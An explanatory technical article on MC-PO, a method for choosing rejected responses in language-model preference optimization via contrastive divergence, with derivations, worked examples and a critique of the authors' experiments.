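# MC-PO: choosing rejected responses for preference optimization with contrastive divergence

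## What MC-PO is and the ideas it builds on

MC-PO (Monte-Carlo-based preference optimization) is a method for training language models on preference data, which consists of prompts with better and worse responses. Such methods usually train on pairs of responses, making the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. But many datasets contain one good response to a prompt and several worse ones, so someone has to decide which of the worse ones to use as the rejected response.

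MC-PO draws the rejected response at random from the stored candidates, with higher odds for those whose probability under the model has risen most since training began. Because the draw depends on the current model, the same prompt may get a different rejected response later in training.

Researchers at Amazon introduced the method in a preprint in February 2025. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the revised version, published on 14 March 2026 in the special track on AI alignment of AAAI-26, a large general conference on AI. Its subtitle is "Your Policy Is Secretly an NLL Estimator", where NLL is the negative log-likelihood, a standard measure of how badly a probability model fits its data. The preprint's subtitle had "Your Reward Model" in place of "Your Policy". This change is smaller than it looks, because in this method the policy,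 meaning the model being trained, also serves as a reward model. The preprint's abstract also announced an online variant, OnMC-PO, which the published abstract doesn't mention.

### From rewards to DPO

The policy $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to a response $y$ given the prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from.

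The older route to a policy that people like is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses, a separate reward model learns from their comparisons to give each response a number $r(x,y)$, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to solve

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

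The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference policy, as measured by the KL divergence. This divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of the log-ratio $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two main reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

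This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The solution multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two responses are equally probable under the reference model and one has a reward higher by $\beta$, the solution makes it about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

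The formula describes the best policy but doesn't give a usable way to compute it, because the normalization constant $Z(x)$, which does the rescaling, is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word pieces from which a model builds text), there are $10^{500}$ responses of exactly 100 tokens. That is too many to add up, and even estimating the sum takes a lot of computation.

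Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets around this with the help of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of pairwise comparisons. Under that model the probability that a person prefers $y_0$ to $y_1$ is

$$p(y_0\succ y_1\mid x)=\frac{\exp(r(x,y_0))}{\exp(r(x,y_0))+\exp(r(x,y_1))}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_0)-r(x,y_1)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the two rewards counts. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference. Put the policy in the place of $\pi^*$, and the loss becomes

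$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_0,y_1)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_0)-r_\theta(x,y_1)\big)\Big],\qquad r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, and each item contains a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_0$ and a rejected response $y_1$. The implicit reward $r_\theta$ is a score computed from the policy itself. Suppose that $\beta=0.1$ and that training has doubled the probability of $y_0$ and halved that of $y_1$. The implicit rewards are then about $+0.07$ and $-0.07$, the logistic function gives 0.535, and the loss on this pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.626. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the approach as much simpler to implement and more stable to train than reinforcement learning, because it needs no separate reward model.

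Each training step raises the log-probability of $y_0$ and lowers that of $y_1$, weighted by $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_0))$. The rejected response therefore affects the size of a step as well as its direction. The weight is one half for every pair at the start of training, when the policy and the reference policy are identical, and shrinks towards zero once the policy separates the pair well. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the language model could degenerate.

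### The usual ways to pick a rejected response

The original DPO recipe leaves little choice about which response to reject. It samples two responses from the reference policy and asks people which is better, and the other becomes the rejected response. Datasets such as UltraFeedback offer more choice. It has 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from different models, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored every response. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned it into pairs by taking the top-scored response as chosen and one of the other three, at random, as rejected. They picked at random rather than taking the lowest-scored response because they wanted diverse pairs and a more challenging task for DPO. The resulting dataset is still in use. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes 61,100 training pairs built by the same recipe.

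The other common practice is to take the lowest-rated response, which makes the gap in ratings as wide as possible. Chen and colleagues present this as typical, and they mention a variant for models that generate their own training data, which samples $n$ responses and pairs the best with the worst. They mistakenly cite Zephyr as an example of the widest-gap rule, but Tunstall and colleagues chose the rejected response at random from those rated below the best. The error matters a little because it makes the field look more committed to easy pairs than it was. Random choice is also an established method, so a new rule has to beat it too.

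In the preprint, the Amazon group criticized these heuristics for lacking a full theoretical justification. That seems fair. A wide gap makes a wrong label less likely, and a random pick adds variety, but neither rule follows from the training objective.

### Fitting a model without its normalization constant

For a rule with a derivation behind it, Chen and colleagues went to an older problem in statistics: how to fit a probability model when its normalization constant is out of reach. The problem is easiest to see without prompts. An unnormalized model gives every outcome $y$ a score $s_\theta(y)$, which can be any real number, and turns the scores into probabilities by

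$$p_\theta(y)=\frac{\exp(s_\theta(y))}{Z_\theta},\qquad Z_\theta=\sum_{y'}\exp(s_\theta(y')).$$

Many researchers call these energy-based models, where the energy is the negative of the score. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) recasts much of the field in these terms, including fine-tuning language models under a KL penalty.

Maximum-likelihood estimation looks for the $\theta$ under which the observed data are most probable. Equivalently, it minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which for one observation $y$ is $-\log p_\theta(y)=-s_\theta(y)+\log Z_\theta$. The first part is easy to differentiate. For the second, Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, works through the step that makes everything else possible. Differentiate the sum $Z_\theta$ term by term and divide by $Z_\theta$, and each outcome's gradient carries the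 weight $\exp(s_\theta(y'))/Z_\theta$, which is just the model's own probability for that outcome. Hence

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{NLL}=-\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y)+\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y')\big].$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the first term raises the score of the observed outcome, and the second lowers the score of each outcome in proportion to the probability the model gives it. The sum that was impossible to compute is now an average, which can be estimated from samples.

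Suppose a model gives three outcomes, A, B and C, scores of 2, 1 and 0, and each score can be adjusted independently. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so $Z_\theta=11.11$ and the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If the observed outcome is B, an update with a step size of one raises B's score by $1-0.245=0.755$ and lowers A's by 0.665 and C's by 0.090. B's probability rises from 24.5% to 55%. Almost all of the decrease is in the score of A, the wrong outcome that had the highest probability.

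### Contrastive divergence

$Z_\theta$ is easy to compute for three outcomes, but for text one needs samples from the model instead. Markov chain Monte Carlo can draw these samples without computing $Z_\theta$. A Markov chain is a random walk in which the next position depends only on the current one. In the Metropolis-Hastings version, which Dai and Du describe, one proposes a move from $y$ to some $y'$, accepts it with probability $\min\{1,\exp(s_\theta(y')-s_\theta(y))\}$, and otherwise stays at $y$. This formula assumes symmetric proposals; asymmetric ones need a correction factor. $Z_\theta$ cancels because the rule compares two outcomes of the same model. If the chain runs for long enough, it visits each outcome with a frequency that matches the outcome's probability under the model.

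The chain may have to run for a very long time, though, and fresh samples are needed after every update. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, also noted that samples from across the model's distribution vary so much that the noise swamps the gradient. He instead started the chain at an observed data point, ran it for one step, and treated the result as a sample from the model. Once the model fits moderately well, the result tends to resemble the data point, so much of the noise cancels between them. If the model fits perfectly, the step leaves the data distribution unchanged and the two terms of the gradient balance. Otherwise the chain moves towards outcomes that the model gives too much probability, and the update lowers their scores.

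In the three-outcome example, let the chain start at the observation B and propose one of the other two outcomes with equal odds at each step. These are its chances of being at each outcome:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| After 1 step | 50.0% | 31.6% | 18.4% |
| After 2 steps | 62.4% | 28.4% | 9.2% |
| After 3 steps | 65.5% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| The model itself | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

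After one step, A already gets the largest downward push, as it should, but C gets twice its proper share. Contrastive divergence is biased in this sense, because its updates do not follow the gradient of the likelihood even when averaged over many runs. They roughly follow the gradient of a different quantity, the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model minus the KL divergence between the distribution after one step and the model. The method is named after this difference. The exact derivative of the difference has a further term, because changing $\theta$ also shifts the landing points. Hinton dropped this term because in simulations it was small and seldom opposed the other two.

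Contrastive divergence is biased, but it can still reach the right solution. If the model can reproduce the data distribution exactly, that solution is a fixed point of both contrastive divergence and maximum likelihood. Otherwise, the two methods generally settle on different solutions. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton, in *On Contrastive Divergence Learning*, proved for a small network that the two disagree for almost every data distribution, and argued that the same holds much more widely. The toy example shows the difference if the three scores depend on a single adjustable number $t$, so that they are $2t$, $t$ and 0, and the data are A 60% of the time, C 40% of the time and never B. No value of $t$ reproduces these frequencies. Maximum likelihood settles on probabilities of 43.8%, 32.3% and 23.8% for A, B and C, while one-step contrastive divergence, with the same random walk as before,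 settles on 41.8%, 32.7% and 25.5%.

That error is small, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton also found a small error in Boltzmann machines, which are networks of binary units. They used machines small enough to compute everything exactly. Across 10,000 random data distributions for the smallest of these, the distance between the two solutions was almost always less than 5% of the error that maximum likelihood left. The distance was larger for distributions that leave large parts of the space nearly empty, as real data tend to do. The models had only a few dozen parameters, far fewer than a language model, so the result is encouraging but limited evidence. How well the method works also depends heavily on the chain. Hinton noted that a chain that hardly moves makes the contrastive divergence small even when the model is far from the data.

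## The mathematical argument for sampling hard negatives

Chen and colleagues apply contrastive divergence to preference data by treating the chosen response as the observed data point. The rejected response then serves as a sample that helps estimate the gradient of a log normalization constant. They argue for hard negatives on the grounds that better samples should give better estimates of this gradient.

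### Preference learning as maximum likelihood

They assume that the chosen response $y_0$ is a draw from $\pi^*$, the exact solution of the KL-penalized reward problem. To such draws they fit the model

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\mu(y\mid x)\,\exp(r_\theta(x,y))}{Z_\theta(x)},\qquad Z_\theta(x)=\sum_{y}\mu(y\mid x)\,\exp(r_\theta(x,y)).$$

Here $\mu$ is the proposal distribution, the source of the candidate responses, and $r_\theta$ is the implicit reward from DPO. The fitted model $p_\theta$ is generally not the policy. If $\mu$ is the reference policy, then $p_\theta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\beta}\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}$, a blend of the reference policy and the current policy. Chen and colleagues set $\beta=0.01$ in their experiments, so the blend is almost entirely the reference policy. If the current policy makes a response 1,000 times as probable as the reference policy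 does, the response's weight in the fitted model rises by only 7% before normalization.

Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on $\theta$, the negative log-likelihood of $y_0$ and its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}=-r_\theta(x,y_0)+\log Z_\theta(x),\qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}=-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_0)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

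This is the same pair of terms as in the three-outcome example, and the second is again out of reach for text.

Ranking noise-contrastive estimation, or RNCE, avoids the sum by turning the fit into a classification task. Take $y_0$, draw $M$ noise samples $y_1,\dots,y_M$ from $\mu$, and train the model to pick out the real data point. Each of the $M+1$ responses is equally likely to be the real one beforehand. If it is $y_i$, the probability of the whole set is $p_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ times $\mu(y_j\mid x)$ for every other $j$. Bayes' rule then gives

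$$P(\text{the data point is }y_0)=\frac{p_\theta(y_0\mid x)/\mu(y_0\mid x)}{\sum_{i=0}^{M}p_\theta(y_i\mid x)/\mu(y_i\mid x)}=\frac{\exp(r_\theta(x,y_0))}{\sum_{i=0}^{M}\exp(r_\theta(x,y_i))}.$$

Both $\mu$ and $Z_\theta$ cancel. The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RNCE}}=-r_\theta(x,y_0)+\log\sum_{i=0}^{M}\exp(r_\theta(x,y_i)).$$

This loss replaces the NLL's sum over all possible responses with a sum over $M+1$ responses. With $M=1$, it becomes $-\log\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_0)-r_\theta(x,y_1))$, which is the DPO loss with the rejected response $y_1$ as the noise sample.

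*Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) proves that with unlimited data, the ranking loss recovers the true conditional distribution for any number of noise samples, even one, provided that the model can represent that distribution. More noise samples make the estimate more efficient, and its efficiency approaches that of maximum likelihood as their number grows. The argument for better rejected responses is therefore that they make training faster and less noisy, since random samples from $\mu$ already lead to the right fit.

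The many-response loss was not new. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, a paper from Tsinghua University by a different Chen, had derived a method called InfoNCA from the same family of estimators. It compares $K$ responses at once and turns their ratings $r_i$ into soft targets $q_i$, which sum to one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(r_\theta(x,y_k))-\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i\,r_\theta(x,y_i),\qquad q_i\propto\exp(r_i/\alpha).$$

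As the constant $\alpha$ goes to zero, only the best-rated response keeps any weight, and the formula becomes the RNCE loss with $M=K-1$. With two responses, this is the DPO loss. A 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 73.8 to 76.3 on MT-bench and from 90.7 to 92.4 on AlpacaEval, two tests of instruction following, when the number of responses per prompt went from two to four. Those runs also used the ratings themselves, so the extra responses may not explain the whole gain.

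Chen and colleagues acknowledge the similarity in their preprint. They add an interpretation of rejected responses as samples that estimate a normalization constant, and a rule for choosing them. DPO doesn't require this interpretation. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) derive DPO as a special case of estimating a likelihood ratio, without a normalization constant.

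### The sampling step

The NLL gradient calls for samples from $p_\theta$, and RNCE draws its noise from $\mu$. MC-PO tries to get closer to $p_\theta$ with its MC kernel, a single random step that starts at the chosen response:

1. Take the candidates $y_1,\dots,y_M$, which stand for samples from $\mu$.
2. Give each response the weight $w_i=\exp(r_\theta(x,y_i))\big/\sum_{j=0}^{M}\exp(r_\theta(x,y_j))$.
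3. Draw one response with these weights as probabilities.

The result becomes the rejected response, and an ordinary DPO update follows.

When training starts, every log-ratio is zero. Five candidates then have a 20% chance each, and MC-PO is the same as DPO with random rejection. Later the log-ratios spread out. Suppose that they are −20, −60, −100, −150 and −200. Such numbers are less extreme than they look, because a log-ratio adds up small changes over every token of a response. With $\beta=0.01$ the implicit rewards are −0.2, −0.6, −1, −1.5 and −2, and the chances are about 39%, 26%, 18%, 11% and 6%. The preference for hard negatives is mild at this $\beta$, and the easiest candidate still comes up about once in 16 draws. (These figures leave the chosen response out of the draw.)

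Chen and colleagues often describe the kernel as sampling by the log-likelihood of the policy, but the formula uses the log-ratio of the policy to the reference policy, which can rank responses differently. Suppose that response A has a log-probability of −100 under the policy and −150 under the reference policy, while B has −80 and −70. B is far more probable under the policy, but the kernel favours A by 1.8 to 1 because A's probability has risen during training and B's has fallen. A hard negative in this sense is a response whose probability has risen most, or fallen least, during training, even if the model is unlikely to write it.

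### One draw instead of an average

Olmin, Lindqvist and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the connection between Noise-Contrastive Estimation and Contrastive Divergence* that RNCE is one-step contrastive divergence with this same kernel. The Amazon group's preprint cites them for RNCE, but the published version omits them from its reference list, although its kernel and its two results on unbiasedness closely follow theirs.

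The equivalence holds when one averages over the kernel's random draw, so that every candidate enters the update with its weight $w_i$ and the result is the RNCE loss over the whole list. MC-PO instead draws one candidate and applies the DPO loss to it. That loss has its own weight, $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_0))$, which is also larger for harder responses, so hardness counts twice, once in the draw and once in the loss. This point and those that follow from it are analysis of the formulas, and neither version of the MC-PO paper discusses them.

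The table continues the example, with the chosen response's log-ratio at zero. It shows how the expected downward push divides among the five candidates, rounded to whole percentages.

| Log-ratio of the candidate | −20 | −60 | −100 | −150 | −200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, then DPO loss | 33% | 26% | 20% | 13% | 9% |
| RNCE loss over all candidates | 39% | 26% | 18% | 11% | 6% |
| Kernel draw, then DPO loss (MC-PO) | 51% | 27% | 14% | 6% | 2% |

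The middle row has the proportions that the NLL gradient requires when candidates come from $\mu$. Random rejection falls a little short of them, and MC-PO overshoots them by more. This happens because the DPO weight is roughly proportional to $\exp(r_\theta(x,y_1))$ when the rejected response scores well below the chosen one, so DPO with random rejection already contains most of the correction that the kernel is meant to supply.

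The double count also changes what training converges to. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, which $\mu$ produces equally often, and A is the chosen response 80% of the time. RNCE converges to a model that gives A a probability of 80%, with the implicit rewards $\log 4\approx1.39$ apart. If the rejected response comes from $p_\theta$ instead, as it nearly does when the kernel has many candidates, the gradients that widen and narrow the gap $d$ between the implicit rewards balance when $0.8\,\sigma(-d)^2=0.2\,\sigma(d)^2$. The solution is $d=\log 2\approx0.69$, where the fitted model gives A a probability of only 67%. In general, the gaps are half as large, which has the same effect on the final policy as doubling $\beta$. This may be harmless, since people tune $\beta$ anyway, but it is not a more accurate maximum-likelihood fit.

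A smaller gap between theory and algorithm is that the kernel's list includes the chosen response, $y_0$. If the kernel draws it, the training pair consists of the same response twice and the gradient is zero. In the example, that would happen in 32% of draws. Contrastive divergence needs these draws to make the updates shrink as the fit improves, but in MC-PO the DPO weight already does that. Chen and colleagues probably left $y_0$ out in practice, since they remark that drawing at random from the kernel, always taking the highest weight and always taking the lowest all coincide when a prompt has a single candidate, which is true only if $y_0$ is not in the list.

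### What the fit aims at

A successful fit makes $p_\theta$ equal to the distribution of chosen responses, written $\pi_c$ here. But people use the policy, not $p_\theta$. Solving $\mu\exp(r_\theta)\propto\pi_c$ for the policy gives

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula directly from the DPO loss, with the distribution of rejected responses in place of $\mu$. The derivation is for chosen and rejected responses that are drawn independently.

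The MC-PO derivation takes the reference policy as $\mu$ and assumes that chosen responses come from $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Under these assumptions, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta^2)$, which is not $\pi^*$. Suppose $\beta=0.01$ and two responses are equally probable under the reference policy, but their rewards differ by 0.01. Then $\pi^*$ makes the better one 2.7 times as probable as the other, while the best policy makes it $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as probable. InfoNCA has a similar mismatch, since its optimality theorem holds for a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_\theta)$, but its loss defines $r_\theta$ with an extra factor of $\beta$.

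The two targets agree at $\beta=1$, but then $p_\theta$ is the policy itself and $Z_\theta=1$, so there is no normalization constant to estimate. The NLL reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues also note this case.

If the chosen responses follow $\mu\exp(r)$ instead of $\pi^*$, DPO has its usual optimum, where $r_\theta$ equals $r$ up to a constant and the policy is $\pi^*$. Bradley-Terry comparisons give the same result, because when a rater compares two responses from $\mu$, each response's probability of winning is the one RNCE would assign it if chosen responses followed $\mu\exp(r)$. The DPO loss itself is therefore sound, and the problem comes from assuming that chosen responses follow $\pi^*$. Real datasets fit neither assumption well, because the chosen response is usually the one a judge rated best of several. Training also stops before the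 loss reaches its minimum, so no one should expect a factor of $10^{43}$ in a trained model.

The source of the chosen responses also decides whether hard negatives are the right ones. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, assume that chosen responses come from the reference policy. For DPO to reach $\pi^*$, rejected responses should then follow

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta},$$

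up to normalization. This favours responses that the target policy makes less probable. MC-PO does the opposite: with the reference policy as $\mu$ and many candidates, its kernel draws in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\beta}$. Once the policy is close to $\pi^*$, the two rules are mirror images. But if chosen responses come from $\pi^*$, as the MC-PO derivation has it, the formula of Pan and colleagues gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{1-\beta}$ as the ideal source. Hard negatives are then right in direction, and for a small $\beta$ they should be far harder than the kernel makes them. The kernel's rule has the correct strength only at $\beta=1/2$.

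### When the gradient estimate is unbiased

Chen and colleagues support the method with two results about unbiasedness, meaning that an estimate is right on average over many draws. Both concern the gradient of $\log Z_\theta$, with $Z_\theta$ estimated by

$$\hat Z_\theta=\frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{i=0}^{M}\exp(r_\theta(x,y_i)).$$

The estimate is unbiased if $y_0$ comes from $p_\theta$ and the other samples come from $\mu$. If all the samples came from $\mu$, the estimate would generally be biased, because the gradient is $\nabla_\theta\hat Z_\theta/\hat Z_\theta$ and its denominator is random. Olmin and colleagues first proved the result by showing that replacing one of the samples with a draw from $p_\theta$ multiplies the probability of each possible set by $\hat Z_\theta/Z_\theta$, which cancels the random denominator.

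Chen and colleagues take this as a reason to sample chosen responses from $p_\theta$, and in the preprint they use it to explain the advantage of online methods. This doesn't follow, because the result covers only one of the two terms in the NLL gradient. If $y_0$ came from $p_\theta$, the other term would average to $-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)]$, the two would cancel, and the model would learn nothing on average. Online training works because a judge picks the best of several samples, so the chosen response no longer follows $p_\theta$. Olmin and colleagues are more cautious, noting that real data come from the data distribution and hoping that the bias shrinks as the model approaches it.

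The other result replaces the condition on $y_0$ with a condition on the proposal distribution, $\mu=p_\theta$. But $p_\theta$ is by definition proportional to $\mu\exp(r_\theta)$, so the two can be equal only if the implicit reward is the same for every response that $\mu$ can produce. If $\mu$ covers all responses, the policy must equal the reference policy, as it does at the start of training. With equal rewards, the kernel draws uniformly. The result therefore holds only when no negative is harder than another, so it can't show that hard negatives are better.

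Even then, the estimate is slightly off when $y_0$ comes from the data, because $y_0$ is one of the $M+1$ terms in the average. In the corresponding theorem, Proposition 5.1 of Olmin and colleagues, the full gradient has the right direction but is only $M/(M+1)$ times the correct size. With one rejected response, this factor is one half, which is also the weight DPO gives every pair at the start of training.

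Their setting also makes the theorem more useful, because they define the model independently of the proposal distribution. One can therefore move the proposal towards the model during training and correct the weights for the change. In their experiments with five-dimensional Gaussian distributions, noise from the current model gave the best convergence, and a proposal that learned to imitate the model did much better than noise from the exact data distribution. This supports using noise that resembles the model, though only in a small problem with corrected weights. MC-PO also moves its noise towards the model, but it keeps the loss that is correct for noise from $\mu$.

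Chen and colleagues also argue that hard negatives produce larger gradients. This is true, since the DPO weight is larger for them. In the running example, the average weight rises 25%, from 0.275 with random rejection to 0.343 with the kernel. But a larger gradient isn't necessarily more accurate, and a 25% higher learning rate would lengthen the steps just as much. The kernel also changes the proportions in which the updates push down different responses, which a higher learning rate can't do, but this change moves them further from the proportions in the NLL gradient.

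## What the authors' experiments show

In the Amazon group's tests, MC-PO usually scored a few points higher than choosing rejected responses at random, though several of these gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. These results are the main evidence for MC-PO, because the mathematics doesn't establish that the kernel improves training.

### Models, data and scoring

Chen and colleagues trained three models. Two, Mistral-7B-SFT and Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, had previously been trained only to imitate example answers. Their preference data came from Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from models such as GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B-chat. The researchers used the top-ranked response as the chosen one and the bottom five as candidates for the rejected one. They dropped the second-ranked response because it can be too close in quality to the first, which makes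 the pair noisy.

The third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a finished chat model from Meta and was trained on its own output. It generated six responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, two at each of three sampling temperatures (a higher temperature gives more varied text). The larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then compared the first two responses, compared the winner with the third, and so on through the sixth. The final winner was the chosen response, and the other five were candidates for the rejected response.

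The experiments compared MC-PO with DPO and nine methods that use other loss functions. MC-PO sampled its rejected response with the kernel, while each of the ten baselines used a random one from the same candidates. DPO is the most informative baseline because it differs from MC-PO only in how it picks the rejected response.

For each method the group tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, so every reported score took 21 training runs of two epochs (passes through the data). They don't mention a separate validation set, so they may have used the benchmark scores to pick the best learning rate. That would inflate the scores of all the methods, including MC-PO.

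They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 general questions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder and more technical ones. On both, a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The judge here was Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407, an open-weight model from Mistral AI.

### Main results

These are the win rates in percent, with standard deviations over the three seeds. OnMC-PO is the online variant.

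| Model and benchmark | DPO | CPO | MC-PO | OnMC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-SFT, AlpacaEval | 25.07 ± 6.81 | 24.27 ± 0.39 | 30.86 ± 0.91 | 30.52 ± 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT, Arena-Hard | 42.01 ± 11.88 | 49.66 ± 0.34 | 52.75 ± 2.00 | 52.90 ± 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, AlpacaEval | 33.74 ± 2.51 | 29.10 ± 1.01 | 35.84 ± 0.31 | 39.70 ± 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, Arena-Hard | 60.25 ± 2.12 | 55.25 ± 0.60 | 63.77 ± 0.81 | 64.21 ± 0.59 |
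| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval | 64.22 ± 1.01 | 65.28 ± 0.54 | 66.90 ± 0.74 | 72.63 ± 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 75.88 ± 0.79 | 77.92 ± 1.78 | 76.71 ± 0.24 | 77.71 ± 0.85 |

MC-PO beats all ten baselines in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, Arena-Hard with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CPO leads by 1.2 points, which is less than the standard deviation of CPO's score.

MC-PO also beats DPO in all six comparisons, but with only three seeds, most of these gaps could be due to chance. In t-tests on the means and deviations in the table, only the 2.7-point gap on AlpacaEval with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is significant at the 5% level. The consistent direction is some evidence for MC-PO, but weaker than six independent wins would be, because both benchmarks test the same trained models.

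The gaps are largest on Mistral, at 5.8 and 10.7 points, although the text of both versions gives them as 4.5 and 9, which doesn't match the table. They are also the least reliable, because DPO's scores varied so much there. If two of the three DPO runs agreed and the third scored much lower, the two better runs would each have scored about 29.0 and 48.9. MC-PO would then lead them by only 1.9 and 3.9 points, much as it does on Llama-3.1-8B-SFT. Part of the benefit may therefore be stability. MC-PO's deviation is smaller than DPO's in all six comparisons, although three runs give only a rough idea of spread.

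On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MC-PO's lead over the best baselines is small. Chen and colleagues suggest that six responses from one model are too similar for the choice among them to matter much. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They could have done so, for example, by training this model with the more varied Nectar candidates.

### Which candidates to reject, and how many

The RNCE loss accepts several rejected responses at once, and the group tried one, two and three of them on Llama-3.1-8B-SFT:

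| Rejected responses | AlpacaEval, random | AlpacaEval, MC-PO | Arena-Hard, random | Arena-Hard, MC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.74 ± 2.51 | 35.84 ± 0.31 | 60.25 ± 2.12 | 63.77 ± 0.81 |
| 2 | 33.73 ± 0.49 | 36.73 ± 0.59 | 61.53 ± 0.29 | 64.53 ± 0.60 |
| 3 | 34.36 ± 0.56 | 37.40 ± 0.13 | 61.16 ± 0.69 | 66.16 ± 0.13 |

This experiment is better evidence for the kernel than the main table is. With two or three rejected responses, MC-PO leads random sampling by 3 to 5 points and every deviation is below 0.7, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the experiment covers only one model and one dataset.

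It is also odd that the gap between the two methods doesn't shrink as the number of draws increases to three. If each draw removes a candidate from the pool, the gap should shrink, because both methods would have the same five responses after five draws. The kernel may be able to draw the same candidate twice, which would give the hardest ones extra weight, but neither version of the paper explains how it makes multiple draws.

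A simpler way to use all the candidates is to pair the chosen response with each of them and run ordinary DPO on the larger dataset. This scored 34.18 on AlpacaEval and 59.62 on Arena-Hard, about the same as DPO with one random rejection and below MC-PO, and it took four times as long to train. More pairs also mean more passes over the same chosen responses, which stop helping fairly soon. MC-PO's AlpacaEval score rose from 32.93 to 35.84 in its second epoch, then fell to 35.01 in its third. The group didn't report results for the natural test, the RNCE loss over all five candidates, which needs no kernel and weights them as the NLL gradient requires.

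MC-PO adds comparatively little training time. Chen and colleagues put the increase at about 30% over DPO, because the policy has to score every candidate before each update. Longer training probably wouldn't let DPO catch up, since it gained little from four times as much training. The 2026 version leaves out the 30% figure.

The researchers also compared the kernel with two fixed rules, Max and Min. Max always rejects the candidate with the highest implicit reward, and Min the one with the lowest. Min did worst and varied most between seeds. The researchers rate the kernel best overall, but equal to Max when all five candidates are available. Hard candidates therefore seem to help, but drawing them in exact proportion to the kernel's weights may not matter. That would fit the mathematics, because MC-PO with one draw doesn't reproduce the NLL gradient's proportions.

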